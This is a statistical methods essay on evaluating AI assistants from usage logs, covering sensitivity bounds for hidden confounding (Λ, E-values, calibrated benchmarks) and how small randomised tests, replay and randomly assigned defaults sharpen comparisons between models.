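A model's name may not show which model answered a request. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. A single name can also cover two models. For example, Fable 5 passed a broad range of biology questions to the older Opus 4.8 (Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so an analyst who attributes those answers to Fable 5 is partly measuring Opus 4.8.

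Some changes may be invisible even to careful users. In the first version of its *System Card* for Fable 5, Anthropic described a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user" and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later revised it. A share that small would barely change an overall average, but Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, whose results could have changed noticeably.

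Outside evaluations can have the same problem. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, based its September assessment of Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later report, so the results may not apply exactly to the version Anthropic released in November.

If the operator records the exact version and safeguards behind each answer, an analyst can define each combination as a separate treatment. Users of a commercial service often can't see this information. They can detect some changes by sending the same set of prompts every day, but they will miss changes that affect only other kinds of prompts.

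### Requests that never get one model

If the log correctly attributes the biology answers to Opus 4.8, it contains no Fable 5 answers to those questions. For this group p is 0, so there is no observed distribution to reweight within the limits set by Λ. The simplest solution is to exclude the group and limit the conclusion to requests that could go to either model.

An analyst who needs a figure for all requests can instead assume the worst and best possible results for the missing group. Suppose the bounds put the new model's success rate between 77.5% and 85% on the requests it can receive, and 5% of all requests never reach it. If it answered every request, its overall success rate would be between 73.6% and 85.8%. This works well when the missing group is small and the outcome is pass or fail. If the group is large or the scores have no natural limits, the range will be too wide to be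 useful.

The situation is worse if the log doesn't record what the blocked requests have in common. They are then grouped with requests that do reach the new model, so p and the bounds look normal, even though no finite Λ is large enough to cover a hidden routing rule of this kind. Asking the operator about its rules is usually better than switching to c-dependence and accepting much wider bounds.

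### Users who affect one another

The notation Y1 and Y0 also assumes that the result of a request depends only on the model that answers it, not on which models other people are using. Suppose the new model succeeds on 90% of requests when it handles a tenth of the traffic, but on only 75% when it handles all of it, because the servers become overloaded and some requests time out. The old model succeeds on 80% either way. A randomised test on a tenth of the traffic would show a 10-point improvement, but switching everyone to the new model would cause a 5-point decline. The bounds with Λ at 1 would not reveal this decline, because no hidden factor influenced the assignment.

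People who work together can affect one another in a similar way. If one programmer's assistant writes confusing code, a colleague's assistant may do worse on the next task. The usual remedy is to assign each team to a single model, or to switch the whole service between models from day to day. The comparison then includes the effects people have on one another within a team or day, but it needs many teams or days because each counts as only one unit.

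Replay can still go wrong if the models can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, leak onto public web pages, and how one agent's work can contaminate another's. If a company tests the old model first, the new one may find material that wasn't there before. The company can reduce this problem by running both models at the same time on a saved copy of the web, where neither can leave anything for the other to find.

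## How strong a hidden confounder should one allow for?

We cannot learn the right value of Λ from logged data, however much we collect. Without difficulty labels, the log shows only that the new assistant received 820 good marks out of 1,000 and the old one 670 out of 1,000. These counts could arise with Λ = 1, if users picked an assistant at random and the new one was 15 points better. They also arose in the original example, where users picked by difficulty, Λ was 4 and the new assistant was 7.5 points worse. A log of a million requests would show the same two percentages in both cases, so no statistical test on the log alone can reject either value.

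An analyst therefore has to argue for a limit on the hidden confounder's strength. The argument can rest on knowledge of how people choose, on an experiment or, most commonly, on the strength of the factors that the log records.

### Recorded factors as a yardstick

We can treat a recorded factor as hidden and see how much the odds of choosing the new assistant change without it. *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) reviews this practice, which statisticians call informal benchmarking. For each request, the analyst estimates p with and without the factor, converts both estimates into odds and divides the larger by the smaller. The largest ratio in the log is the benchmark, because Λ has to bound the ratio for every request.

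Suppose a log records the task type and whether the user is established or recent, with 1,000 requests in each of the four groups. The last three columns show the factor by which the odds change when we leave something out.

| Task | User | p | Odds | Without task type | Without tenure | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Established | 0.8 | 4.00 | 2.15 | 1.71 | 3.27 |
| Coding | Recent | 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
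| Writing | Established | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Writing | Recent | 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 1.56 | 2.85 |

For example, if we left out task type, we would give all established users a p of 0.65, or odds of 1.86. The true odds for their coding requests are 4, which is 2.15 times as high, so the benchmark for task type is 2.15. The benchmarks are 1.71 for tenure and 3.27 for both together. If the improvement in this log has a breakdown value of 1.9, a hidden factor would have to be stronger than tenure to account for all of it. A factor as strong as task type could do so if it was also closely enough related to answer quality.

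However, the hidden factor may be stronger than any factor in the log. Companies record what is easy to record, such as device, language and tenure, and these may matter less than the difficulty of a request or the skill of the user. In the example of the two assistants, difficulty has a benchmark of 4. If the log had contained only weak factors, the analyst would have set a much lower limit.

Overlapping factors can also make a benchmark too low. If the log above also recorded whether each prompt contained code, and this matched the task type perfectly, leaving out task type alone would change nothing, so its benchmark would fall from 2.15 to 1. Leaving out related factors together avoids this problem.

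Other problems push the benchmark up. In a group of 20 requests with a true p of 0.8, 18 could easily go to the new assistant by chance, which would make the estimated odds 9 when the true odds are 4. Since the benchmark is a maximum, one small group like this can determine it. A factor such as device can also have a high benchmark without causing any bias if it affects which assistant people use but not what they ask for.

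#### Leaving out more factors

Leaving out more factors at once doesn't always raise the benchmark as it should. Borodjiev (2026) tested this in a bachelor's thesis, *Leave-Multiple-Out Informal Benchmarking*, using simulated data with ten independent factors of different strengths. If all ten were hidden, the correct Λ would be about 245. The benchmark from leaving out all ten was 37 with 1,000 units, 52 with 10,000 and 71 with 100,000. Even 71 is only 29% of the correct value. At each sample size, leaving out only eight or nine factors gave a slightly higher benchmark.

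The correct value depends on units for which all ten factors have their strongest possible effect in the same direction. Such units are so rare that even a large sample may contain none. When Borodjiev added two of them to samples of 10,000, the benchmark rose. A calculation from the true rule for assigning treatment also fell well short of the correct value, so estimation error was not the main cause of the shortfall. A benchmark that stops rising as the analyst leaves out more factors is therefore weak evidence that hidden confounding has an upper limit. The simulation had independent factors and a simple assignment rule, so the shortfall in a real usage log could be larger or smaller.

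### Hidden confounding as a multiple of measured confounding

A benchmark is itself an estimate, but analysts usually compare it with the breakdown value as if it were exact. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, make the benchmark part of the assumption instead:

hidden confounding ≤ k × measured confounding

The analyst chooses k and calculates bounds that allow for sampling error in the measured part as well. (The paper writes k as Γ, but it is not the Γ of Rosenbaum's model.)

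The simplest version measures recorded and hidden confounding by how far each moves the estimated effect. In the example of the two assistants, adjusting for difficulty moves the estimate from +15 points to −7.5, a shift of 22.5 points. If difficulty is the most influential recorded factor, and hidden confounding is at most k times as strong, the true effect lies within 22.5k points of −7.5. This range includes zero once k reaches one third, so a hidden factor with a third of difficulty's influence could account for the whole decline.

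This measure depends on a factor's relation to both the outcome and the choice of assistant, so a factor that affects only the choice would add nothing to it. Its drawback is that it doesn't show how strongly the hidden factor would have to influence users' choices.

McClean and colleagues apply this version to 5,000 births in Pennsylvania. After they adjusted for recorded factors, babies of mothers who smoked weighed an estimated 272 grams less (95% confidence interval 184 to 360). Leaving out the parents' education, the most influential recorded factor, changed the estimate by 47 grams. If both numbers were exact, hidden confounding would have to be 272/47, or 5.8, times as strong as education to make a zero effect possible. Allowing for sampling error in the 272 grams alone lowers this multiple to 184/47, or 3.9. But the 47 grams are uncertain too, with an interval from 0 to 118. The calibrated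 analysis allows for both errors and gives a multiple of about 3.

Allowing for the extra uncertainty can make a result look less fragile. When k was below 2, the calibrated interval ended further from zero than the ordinary one. Both estimates come from the same births, so their errors can partly cancel.

Another version of the model limits the odds and, like Rosenbaum's model, compares two values of a factor with each other. In the log above, task type would then count as 4 (coding against writing for established users) instead of 2.15. A maximum over every combination of characteristics is hard to estimate from data, so McClean and colleagues use the largest coefficient in a logistic regression where every factor is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

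We can adapt the idea to Λ by raising the benchmark to the power k, because the model measures the strength of confounding on a logarithmic scale. With a benchmark of 2.15, "twice as strong as task type" means a Λ of 2.15², or 4.6. The breakdown value of 1.9 corresponds to a k of 0.84. k is often easier to discuss than Λ, since people who know the product may have an opinion about whether users' hidden reasons matter 84% as much as the type of task.

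The version based on changes in the estimate would also work for a quantile effect, because its bounds are the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the largest change. But the paper gives confidence intervals only for average effects, so an analyst would need to develop and check intervals for quantiles.

McClean and colleagues warn that people could abuse these models by choosing weak factors for the benchmark, which makes the multiple needed to overturn a result look impressively large. An analyst can reduce this risk by naming the factors before seeing the results. The model also fails if no recorded factor matters, because measured confounding is then zero, and so is the limit on hidden confounding, whatever k is.

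### When one limit has to hold for every request

Borodjiev's correct Λ was 245 because of units so extreme that even samples of 100,000 rarely contain anything close to them. Under Tan's assumption, a few unusual requests can make any reasonable Λ wrong. Suppose 5% of requests come from people whose employers block the old assistant, and the log doesn't record this. As with a hidden routing rule, no finite Λ covers these requests, even if 1.2 would be enough for the other 95%.

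Several alternatives avoid this problem or narrow the bounds in another way. They differ in what the analyst has to defend.

| Type of limit | What the analyst has to defend | What remains unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Λ for every request | Hidden factors never change the odds by more than Λ | Their influence on the outcome |
| Share of confounded requests | At most a share ε of requests is confounded | The strength of confounding within that share |
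| Λ for most requests | Λ holds for all but a share δ | Confounding in the remaining share |
| Average strength | Hidden factors explain a limited share of the variation in the correct weights | The strength for any single request |
| Λ plus a limit on the outcome | Hidden factors also have limited influence on the outcome | The number of confounded requests |

#### A limited share of confounded requests

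*Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2020) assumes that a share ε of units may be confounded to any degree, and that the treatment is as good as random for the rest, given their recorded characteristics. In the paper's example, parents' smoking might distort a comparison of liver disease between adolescents who drink and those who don't, but only in families where the parents smoke at home.

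In the worst case for the log of the two assistants, the new assistant would have failed on every confounded request that went to the old one, and the old one would have succeeded on every confounded request that went to the new one. The average effect would then be −42.5 points on confounded requests and +15 on the rest, so the overall effect reaches zero when ε is 15/57.5, or 26%.

This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it also depends on the assumption that, among requests with the same recorded characteristics, whether a request is confounded is unrelated to which assistant answered it and what mark it got. Bonvini and Kennedy make this assumption largely because the calculation is very demanding without it.

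Without it, far fewer confounded requests could produce the same log. Suppose 183 of the 2,000 requests are impossible for either assistant, and all of them went to the old one. Users chose an assistant at random for the other 1,817, and both assistants succeed on 82% of these. The new assistant then gets 820 good marks out of 1,000 and the old one gets 670, as in the log, even though the assistants are equally good and only 9% of the requests are confounded.

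*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) drops the extra assumption and derives sharp bounds for comparisons of two treatments with pass or fail outcomes. The simpler method is still useful as a warning, because a result that looks fragile under the extra assumption will look at least as fragile without it.

Bonvini and Kennedy's main formula also needs outcomes with a known minimum and maximum. Ratings from 1 to 5 meet this condition, but minutes of work saved don't.

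#### Quantiles and averages of confounding strength

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* keeps Λ but lets a share δ of each group's units exceed it by any amount. With δ at 5%, for instance, Λ has to cover only the 95% quantile of confounding strength instead of the maximum. Setting δ to zero gives Tan's model, and setting Λ to 1 gives a model in which some units can be confounded to any degree and the rest are not confounded.

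If outcomes have no natural limits, units that could only have received one treatment could make the average effect any number. The paper therefore estimates an average that weights each unit by q(1 − q), which is largest when both treatments were equally likely and zero when one was certain. In the example with employers, the result would leave out the 5% of requests that could only have gone to one assistant. Analysts can try many combinations of Λ and δ without correcting for the number of attempts, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

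Huang and Pimentel (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds*, instead limit how much hidden factors change the weights on average. Their parameter, a kind of R² that runs from 0 to 1, measures the share of the variation in the correct weights that is due to hidden factors. A few requests with extreme weights need not raise it much. The paper also gives a formal way to benchmark the parameter against recorded factors. The resulting intervals can be narrower and more stable than those from Tan's model, but a share of the variation in weights may be harder to picture than a change in a user's odds.

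#### Limits on the outcome as well

Limiting only Λ allows a hidden factor to predict the outcome perfectly, which few real factors do. *Distributionally Enhanced Marginal Sensitivity Model and Bounds* (Zhang, Xu and Tan, 2025) adds a second limit, on how strongly the factor is related to the outcome. It also describes an earlier version of this limit, which caps how far the factor can move the average outcome. We can apply the earlier version's formula to the six severity scores used above, which had a mean of 3.5. At Λ = 2 alone, their mean on the old model's requests could be as high as 5.5. If we also assume that knowing the hidden factor never changes the expected severity by more than 1.5 points, the highest possible mean falls to 4.25.

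The newer sensitivity model also limits how much more or less common any outcome can become once the hidden factor is known. Both limits are therefore ratios, and swapping their values doesn't change the bounds. A limit of 2 on the choice of model and 3 on the outcome gives the same range as 3 and 2. The range is narrower than under Λ alone, but the analyst must now justify two limits and can't estimate either from the log.

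Other methods also describe confounding with two quantities. *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (2021) expresses the bias as the product of a hidden factor's imbalance between the groups and how strongly that factor is related to the outcome. If the new assistant's users were half a standard deviation more skilled, and each standard deviation of skill added 6 points to a score, the bias would be 3 points. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses the shares of the variation in the treatment and in the outcome that hidden factors explain. Product teams may find such quantities easier to judge than Λ, for example by surveying users' skill.

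#### A different Λ for different groups

Most of these alternatives are for average effects. For quantile effects, the easiest way to avoid a single worst-case limit is to let Λ vary with a recorded characteristic, which the general bounds of Masten, Poirier and Ren allow.

Suppose that, for both work and personal accounts, the old and new assistants each handle half of the requests, and users fail 50% of the time with the old one and 40% with the new one. The company thinks Λ could be as high as 1.5 for work accounts, where managers may steer people towards one assistant, but no more than 1.1 for personal ones. With Λ = 1.5 for everybody, the new assistant could be up to 8.3 points worse. If work accounts make up 20% of requests and we use each group's own limit, the new assistant must be at least 2.9 points better. We could apply the same limits to the distribution of scores within each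 group, average the results and read off the quantiles. Using separate limits works only if the log records the type of account and the company has a reason for treating the two groups differently.

### E-values in research on language models

No published study appears to have used the marginal sensitivity model to evaluate an AI system. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) probably came closest in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, where they calculated a related measure, the E-value. They asked ten open language models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and studied which cues influenced the answers. The cues included the order of the two names, the popularity of each item and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest". They also asked the models for the underlying numbers and checked whether those implied the right answer.

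For each cue, Lehmann and colleagues divided a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when it didn't. They calculated this risk ratio on a subset of questions in which the measured cues varied independently of one another. An unmeasured property of the items could still affect the results, so they converted each risk ratio R into an E-value:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

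The formula comes from a limit on how much a hidden factor can inflate a risk ratio. If the factor is related to the cue by a risk ratio of x and to the outcome by a risk ratio of y, it can multiply the observed ratio by at most xy/(x + y − 1). The E-value is the value of x at which this limit equals R when x and y are equal. It is therefore the smallest strength that two equally strong relationships would need to account for R.

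| Cue | E-value |
|---|---|
| Order of the names, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.28 |
| Popularity and word association | About 1.1 to 1.6 |
| The model's own numbers, larger models | Above 2 |

The E-value is highest for name order, where it is least needed, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question with the names in both orders, so no hidden property of the items could have influenced the order. They didn't control which items were popular, though. A famous river may differ from an obscure one in many ways that affect a model's answer, and the low E-values suggest that fairly weak hidden factors could explain the popularity results.

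The paper also cautions against comparing risk ratios between models, because they depend on how accurate a model is without the cue. The same caution applies to E-values. If a cue adds 10 percentage points to a model's accuracy, the E-value is 1.69 when accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and 1.5 when it rises from 80% to 90%.

An E-value and Λ are different quantities. Λ is an assumption that the analyst makes before calculating bounds, while an E-value is a result, like a breakdown value. Λ limits only the hidden confounder's relationship with the treatment, as an odds ratio, whereas an E-value concerns its relationships with both the treatment and the outcome, as risk ratios. In the log of the two assistants, the old one failed 33/18, or 1.83, times as often as the new one. The breakdown value of Λ is also 1.83, but the E-value is 3.07. The E-value is higher because its calculation doesn't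 allow the confounder to predict failure perfectly, so the confounder must be more closely related to the choice of assistant to have the same effect.

The E-value also depends on whether we count failures or successes. The new assistant succeeded 1.22 times as often as the old one (82/67), which gives an E-value of only 1.75 for the same log. The breakdown value of Λ is 1.83 either way. Analysts who report an E-value for an improvement in an AI system should therefore give both versions, or at least choose one before seeing the results.

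Lehmann and colleagues also found that larger models answered more accurately, but they calculated E-values only for the cues within each model, not for the differences between models. These E-values don't measure how strongly hidden factors influence people's choice of assistant, and there appear to be no published estimates of Λ for that choice that could serve as a starting point.

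## What can a small randomised test add?

We can't learn Λ from a log because users chose the model for every request in it. Assigning the model at random for a few hundred requests avoids hidden selection, but such a test is usually much smaller than the log.

### A log, an experiment and replay

Jin and Syrgkanis divide the evaluation of a model into two problems: what it would have written, and how people would have rated it. Replay solves the first, and a small experiment with randomly assigned models solves the second. The method of Jin and Syrgkanis rests on a causal graph with these arrows:

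- The prompt and the user's hidden state, such as taste or skill, affect which model the user picks.
- The prompt and the model affect the answer.
- The prompt, the answer and the hidden state affect the rating.

The graph has no arrow from the hidden state to the answer, and none directly from the model to the rating. The second restriction would fail if users saw the model's name and rated a familiar brand higher.

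An invented example shows why the ratings can't come from the log. Half the readers of a summarising service prefer short summaries and half prefer detailed ones. The new model writes a short summary 70% of the time, and the old model 20%.

| Readers who prefer | Approve a short summary | Approve a long summary | Choose the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Detail | 40% | 70% | 20% |

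In the log, readers approve 77% of the new model's summaries and 66% of the old one's. Comparing summaries of equal length doesn't remove the bias, because two-thirds of the short summaries in the log went to readers who like them. This raises approval of short summaries to 73%, compared with 70% for long ones. When models are assigned at random, approval is 65% for short summaries and 70% for long ones. In replay, 70% of the new model's summaries are short, compared with 20% of the old one's. Expected approval is therefore 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 70% = 66.5% for the new model and 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 70% = 69% for the old one. The new model is 2.5 points worse, although it led by 11 points in the log.

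The experiment alone could also show this, by comparing average approval under each model. Replay makes the comparison more precise, because a rating of a short summary helps estimate approval for both models, whichever one wrote it. If length is the only feature of a summary that affects approval, then with 200 randomised sessions the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points for the direct comparison and 3.3 points with replay.

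The method needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Participants switch back to their favourite model |
| Replay gives the answers that users would have got, and the experiment covers the same range of answers | The stored prompt lacks a document that the model saw |
| People rate a given answer the same way whether or not they chose the model | Participants resent losing their usual model |
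| For a given prompt and model, the hidden state doesn't affect the answer | The user replies and the conversation continues |
| The experiment has the same mix of prompts as the use that the company cares about | Only free accounts took part |

Let r(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment for prompt x and answer m. Jin and Syrgkanis prove in four steps that averaging r(x, m) over a model's replayed answers gives the model's true value:

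1. Random assignment makes the hidden state unrelated to the model, and the hidden state doesn't affect the answer. The people who received answer m in the experiment are therefore typical of everyone with prompt x, and r(x, m) contains no selection bias.
2. People would rate an answer the same way if the company gave everybody the same model, so r(x, m) still applies in that case.
3. Replay shows how often a model gives each answer to prompt x. Averaging r(x, m) over those answers gives the model's value on that prompt.
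4. Averaging over the experiment's prompts gives the model's overall value, because they have the right mix.

The proof doesn't use the log. It is about average ratings, but we can adapt it to quantiles by replacing each rating with 1 if it is y or less and 0 otherwise. The same steps then give each model's distribution function without any Λ.

### Does the log still help?

The log can still make the estimate of r(x, m) more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods, of which one ignores the log, one uses only the log, and four combine it with the experiment. Those four use the log to find useful features of the text, to make a first prediction that the experiment corrects, or to fit one model to both datasets. The simplest pooled method, CVCI (cross-validated causal inference), chooses the weight on the log that best predicts the randomised ratings. They judged each method by its regret,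 the average score lost by recommending the method's preferred model for a prompt instead of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jin and Syrgkanis ran a semi-synthetic test using real news stories and ratings generated by a known artificial rule. They varied the strength of hidden selection (six levels), the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 ratings) and the size of the experiment (20 or 100 ratings). CVCI had the lowest regret in 12 of the 24 settings, but no method led by more than 0.0021 in any setting. With 100 randomised ratings, the method that used only the experiment did best in five of the six settings with the larger log and in none with the smaller log. This method ignores the log, so a larger log can't have improved it. Either the extra data made the other methods worse or the differences are partly chance.

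The summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems. An AI judge scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four types of simulated user gave these qualities different weights. Across 48 settings, CVCI's regret was on average 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting. The figure was 7.9% for the log alone, 8.8% for the experiment alone and 77.6% for the method that used the log only to find features. With a log of 2,000 ratings and one way of scoring, regret changed as follows when the experiment grew:

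| Method | 20 randomised ratings | 200 randomised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |

With 200 randomised ratings, the log was no longer needed. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, but its regret was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170 in the runs with 20 ratings and a larger log. Differences of about 0.003 may therefore be due to chance.

The coding test used real software issues and stored patches, with 2,000 logged ratings and 100 randomised ones. When the score depended only on a patch's size, locality and focus, the method that finds features in the log did better than the better of CVCI and the log alone, by 0.0039. When the score also gave full weight to whether the patch worked, the method did worse by 0.0415. The features it finds predict a patch's size, locality and focus much better than they predict whether it works.

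No method was best in every case, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any decision with a live randomised test. They created the logs and experiments by resampling stored answers, so their results don't show how the methods would perform with real users' choices. The log alone did well at summarisation, which suggests that the simulated selection did little harm there, but a company can't count on the selection in its own log being as harmless.

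A larger log can only partly make up for a small experiment. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion* (Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses a correlation, which the analyst chooses, to describe how closely the log reflects true effects. Unless that correlation is exactly 1, uncertainty about the average effect stays above a fixed level however large the log becomes.

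### Conversations and unfamiliar answers

The fourth assumption fails in most conversations, because users' follow-up messages depend on their skill and taste. An expert who notices a mistake can steer the model towards a better second answer. The company can still randomise whole conversations and compare the average results directly, but it loses the precision that replay adds.

The method also fails for answers unlike any in the experiment. If the new model responds to some prompts by building a working web page, and no participant rated one, the experiment contains no information about how people would rate it. A statistical model fitted to the other ratings will still produce a number, but only by extrapolating. Similarly, *Feasible Fusion* (2026) reports that earlier methods for combining trials with logs have guarantees only for the kinds of units that took part in the trial.

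The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment. If next month's model writes similar answers, the old ratings may still give a reasonable estimate for it, but this requires a further assumption.

### Showing that a chosen Λ is too small

An experiment can also test an assumed value of Λ. If that value is large enough, the bounds computed from the log must contain the true effect. A trial result clearly outside the bounds therefore shows that hidden confounding is stronger than the analyst assumed, provided the trial and the log measure the same effect. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn this into a statistical test. The smallest Λ that the test doesn't reject is a lower confidence limit for the strength of confounding in the log.

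In the invented usage log, the new assistant led by 10 points on average, and the bounds at Λ = 1.5 ran from 3.6 to 16.4. Suppose the company now assigns the assistants at random in some sessions and finds a gain of only 2 points. If the standard deviation is again 20 and we ignore sampling error in the log, the trial gives these limits:

| Randomised sessions | 95% interval for the gain | Λ must be at least |
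|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 1.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited | exactly 2 | 1.66 |

With 2,000 sessions, an analyst who had assumed a Λ of 1.25 would have to reject that value. The trial can also provide a minimum Λ for later logs from the same users, which informal benchmarking with recorded factors can't guarantee.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues test averages, but we could make the same comparison with the quantile bounds. If the trial showed a gain of 2 points at every quantile, Λ would have to be at least 1.38 to explain the gap between the observational and trial results at the median, and at least 2.04 at the 90% quantile. The tail would give stronger evidence of confounding, but estimating it takes more sessions. An analyst who tests several quantiles also has to correct for the number of tests.

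The Women's Health Initiative shows that even weak confounding can be enough to explain away an apparent effect. Its observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease and stroke, but its randomised trial indicated the opposite. Researchers later identified the time since a woman had started the therapy as a strong hidden confounder. For heart disease, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the confounding strength was at least 1.22, above the breakdown value of 1.16. When they excluded women who had used the therapy before, this lower limit fell to 1.01, just below the new breakdown value of 1.02. For stroke, the lower limit still exceeded the breakdown value after this exclusion, which is consistent with experts' suspicion that other confounders remained.

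#### When the trial agrees with the log

If the trial had also shown a gain of 10 points, the test would not reject any Λ, not even 1. But there could still be strong hidden selection:

- The hidden factor may affect people's choices but not quality. Λ could then be 5 while the lower limit stays near 1.
- Biases may cancel. The log could overstate the gain by 6 points on coding requests and understate it by 6 points on an equal number of writing requests.
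- The average may be right while the tails are wrong. If users kept both their easiest and their riskiest requests away from the new assistant, its mean might not change, but its worst failures would be missing from the log.
- The trial may be too small. With 400 sessions, its interval would run from 6.1 to 13.9, so it could miss a bias of almost 4 points.

Disagreement isn't conclusive evidence of confounding either, because it may arise when the trial included different kinds of users and the recorded characteristics don't capture the difference.

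### A randomly assigned default

A company may be unwilling to force a model on anyone, but it can randomise which assistant opens by default and let users switch. The default is then an instrument, just as a randomised menu order would be. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen illustrate their bounds with a trial in which some participants don't follow their assignment. We can read their numbers as the results of an experiment with defaults:

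| Default | Sessions using the new assistant | Good marks, new assistant | Good marks, old assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 45% | 34% |
| New | 70% | 60% | 40% |

We calculate the bounds by applying Tan's model separately to the users with each default. At Λ = 1.6, if everyone with the old default had used the new assistant, between 33.2% and 59.4% of its marks would have been good. For those with the new default, the range is 53.3% to 64.5%. Because the defaults were assigned at random, the true rate in a large sample must be the same in both groups, so it lies where the two ranges overlap, between 53.3% and 59.4%. The same reasoning puts the old assistant's rate between 30.2% and 40.1%. The new assistant is therefore better by 13.1 to 29.3 percentage points.

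With Tan's model alone, we average the ranges for the two groups instead of taking their overlap, which gives an effect of −4.7 to +32.1 points. The instrument alone, with no limit on Λ, gives −11.8 to +48.2 points. Only the combination shows that the new assistant is better, and this holds up to a Λ of 3.2.

The instrument can also show that Λ is too small. When Λ is below 1.375, the two groups' ranges for the new assistant don't overlap, so no single success rate could have produced the data. Overlap doesn't prove that the chosen Λ is large enough. The statistical test for overlap can also miss a Λ that is too small. In one simulated setting with pass or fail outcomes and 12,000 units, it rejected the incorrect value Λ = 1 in only 40.8% of runs.

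Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen applied the method to a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave uninsured adults a chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Some winners didn't enrol and some losers got Medicaid another way, much as users can override a default. In data on 22,170 adults, Medicaid appeared to increase emergency-department visits. When the analysis didn't use the lottery, the 95% confidence band for this effect first included zero at a Λ of 1.38 or 1.49, depending on the method, compared with just above 1.60 when it did.

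#### What has to hold for a default

Even a randomly assigned default must meet other conditions to be a valid instrument. It must change which assistant people use, and some users with each default must choose each assistant. It must also affect the result only through the assistant that answers. A "recommended" label could break this last condition by raising people's ratings, and a reminder could break it by encouraging them to write better prompts. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) names reminders and changes in other preparation as possible violations in its own experiment. Users who switch only after the default assistant fails are another risk, which the company can reduce by attributing the whole task to the assistant the user tried first.

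The limit Λ now applies within each default group, so a value chosen for an ordinary log may not be suitable here. The published bounds cover averages, but we could extend them to quantiles by treating "a score of y or less" as a yes-or-no outcome and taking the overlap at each y. The resulting bounds would be valid but might not be sharp.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar design at Alibaba, where random access to an AI assistant served as an instrument for how much customer-service agents used it. It estimated the effect on agents who used the assistant more because they had access, without assuming a limit on Λ. In the example above, the corresponding estimate, for users who follow the default, is 42 points, assuming that nobody does the opposite of their default. The effect on all users is at most 29 points if Λ is 1.6, so users who follow the default may not be typical.

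The company may not need either calculation if it is only deciding which default to set. Changing the default raised the share of good marks from 37.3% to 54%, and random assignment makes this a fair and direct test of that choice. Λ is useful if the company plans to withdraw the old assistant.

### When is an experiment worth its cost?

For the invented log, we can calculate how small Λ would have to be for unlimited logged data to give as narrow a range as an experiment:

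| Randomised sessions | 95% margin for the mean gain | Λ that gives the same margin in an unlimited log |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | 1.64 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | 1.05 |

An analyst can rarely justify a limit as low as 1.28, so 400 randomised ratings will usually give stronger evidence about a moderate average effect than any number of logged ratings.

Bounds from a log can be enough when the breakdown value is so high that the company considers stronger selection implausible. Logs are also better suited to rare failures. An experiment would need about 4,700 sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A log with millions of sessions measures both rates precisely, and hidden selection would need a Λ of 2 to explain the whole difference.

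A company can also randomise only part of its traffic. Suppose free accounts make up 60% of requests and a large trial on them shows a gain of 2 points. If the log looks the same for paid accounts as for free ones, its bounds for paid accounts at Λ = 2 run from −0.9 to 20.9 points. The overall gain then lies between 0.8 and 9.6 points. This range excludes zero, whereas the bounds from the log alone include it. *Improve Sensitivity Analysis Synthesizing Randomized Clinical Trials With Limited Overlap* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) develops an estimator for trials that exclude part of the population, and proves that it narrows the log's bounds under a condition on the sensitivity parameter.

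If ratings are the main expense, a cheap AI judge can do most of the scoring. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five systems on 4,961 prompts from Arena, with trusted labels that cost 16 times as much as the judge's scores. They calibrated the judge using trusted labels for 5% of the data, and ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals based on the uncalibrated scores never contained the true value.

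If the log and the experiment both rely on a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers, neither helps. Nor can they rule out a type of failure that is absent from both. If 200 randomised sessions with the new model contain no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The absence of such failures from the log doesn't lower that figure if hidden selection kept them out.
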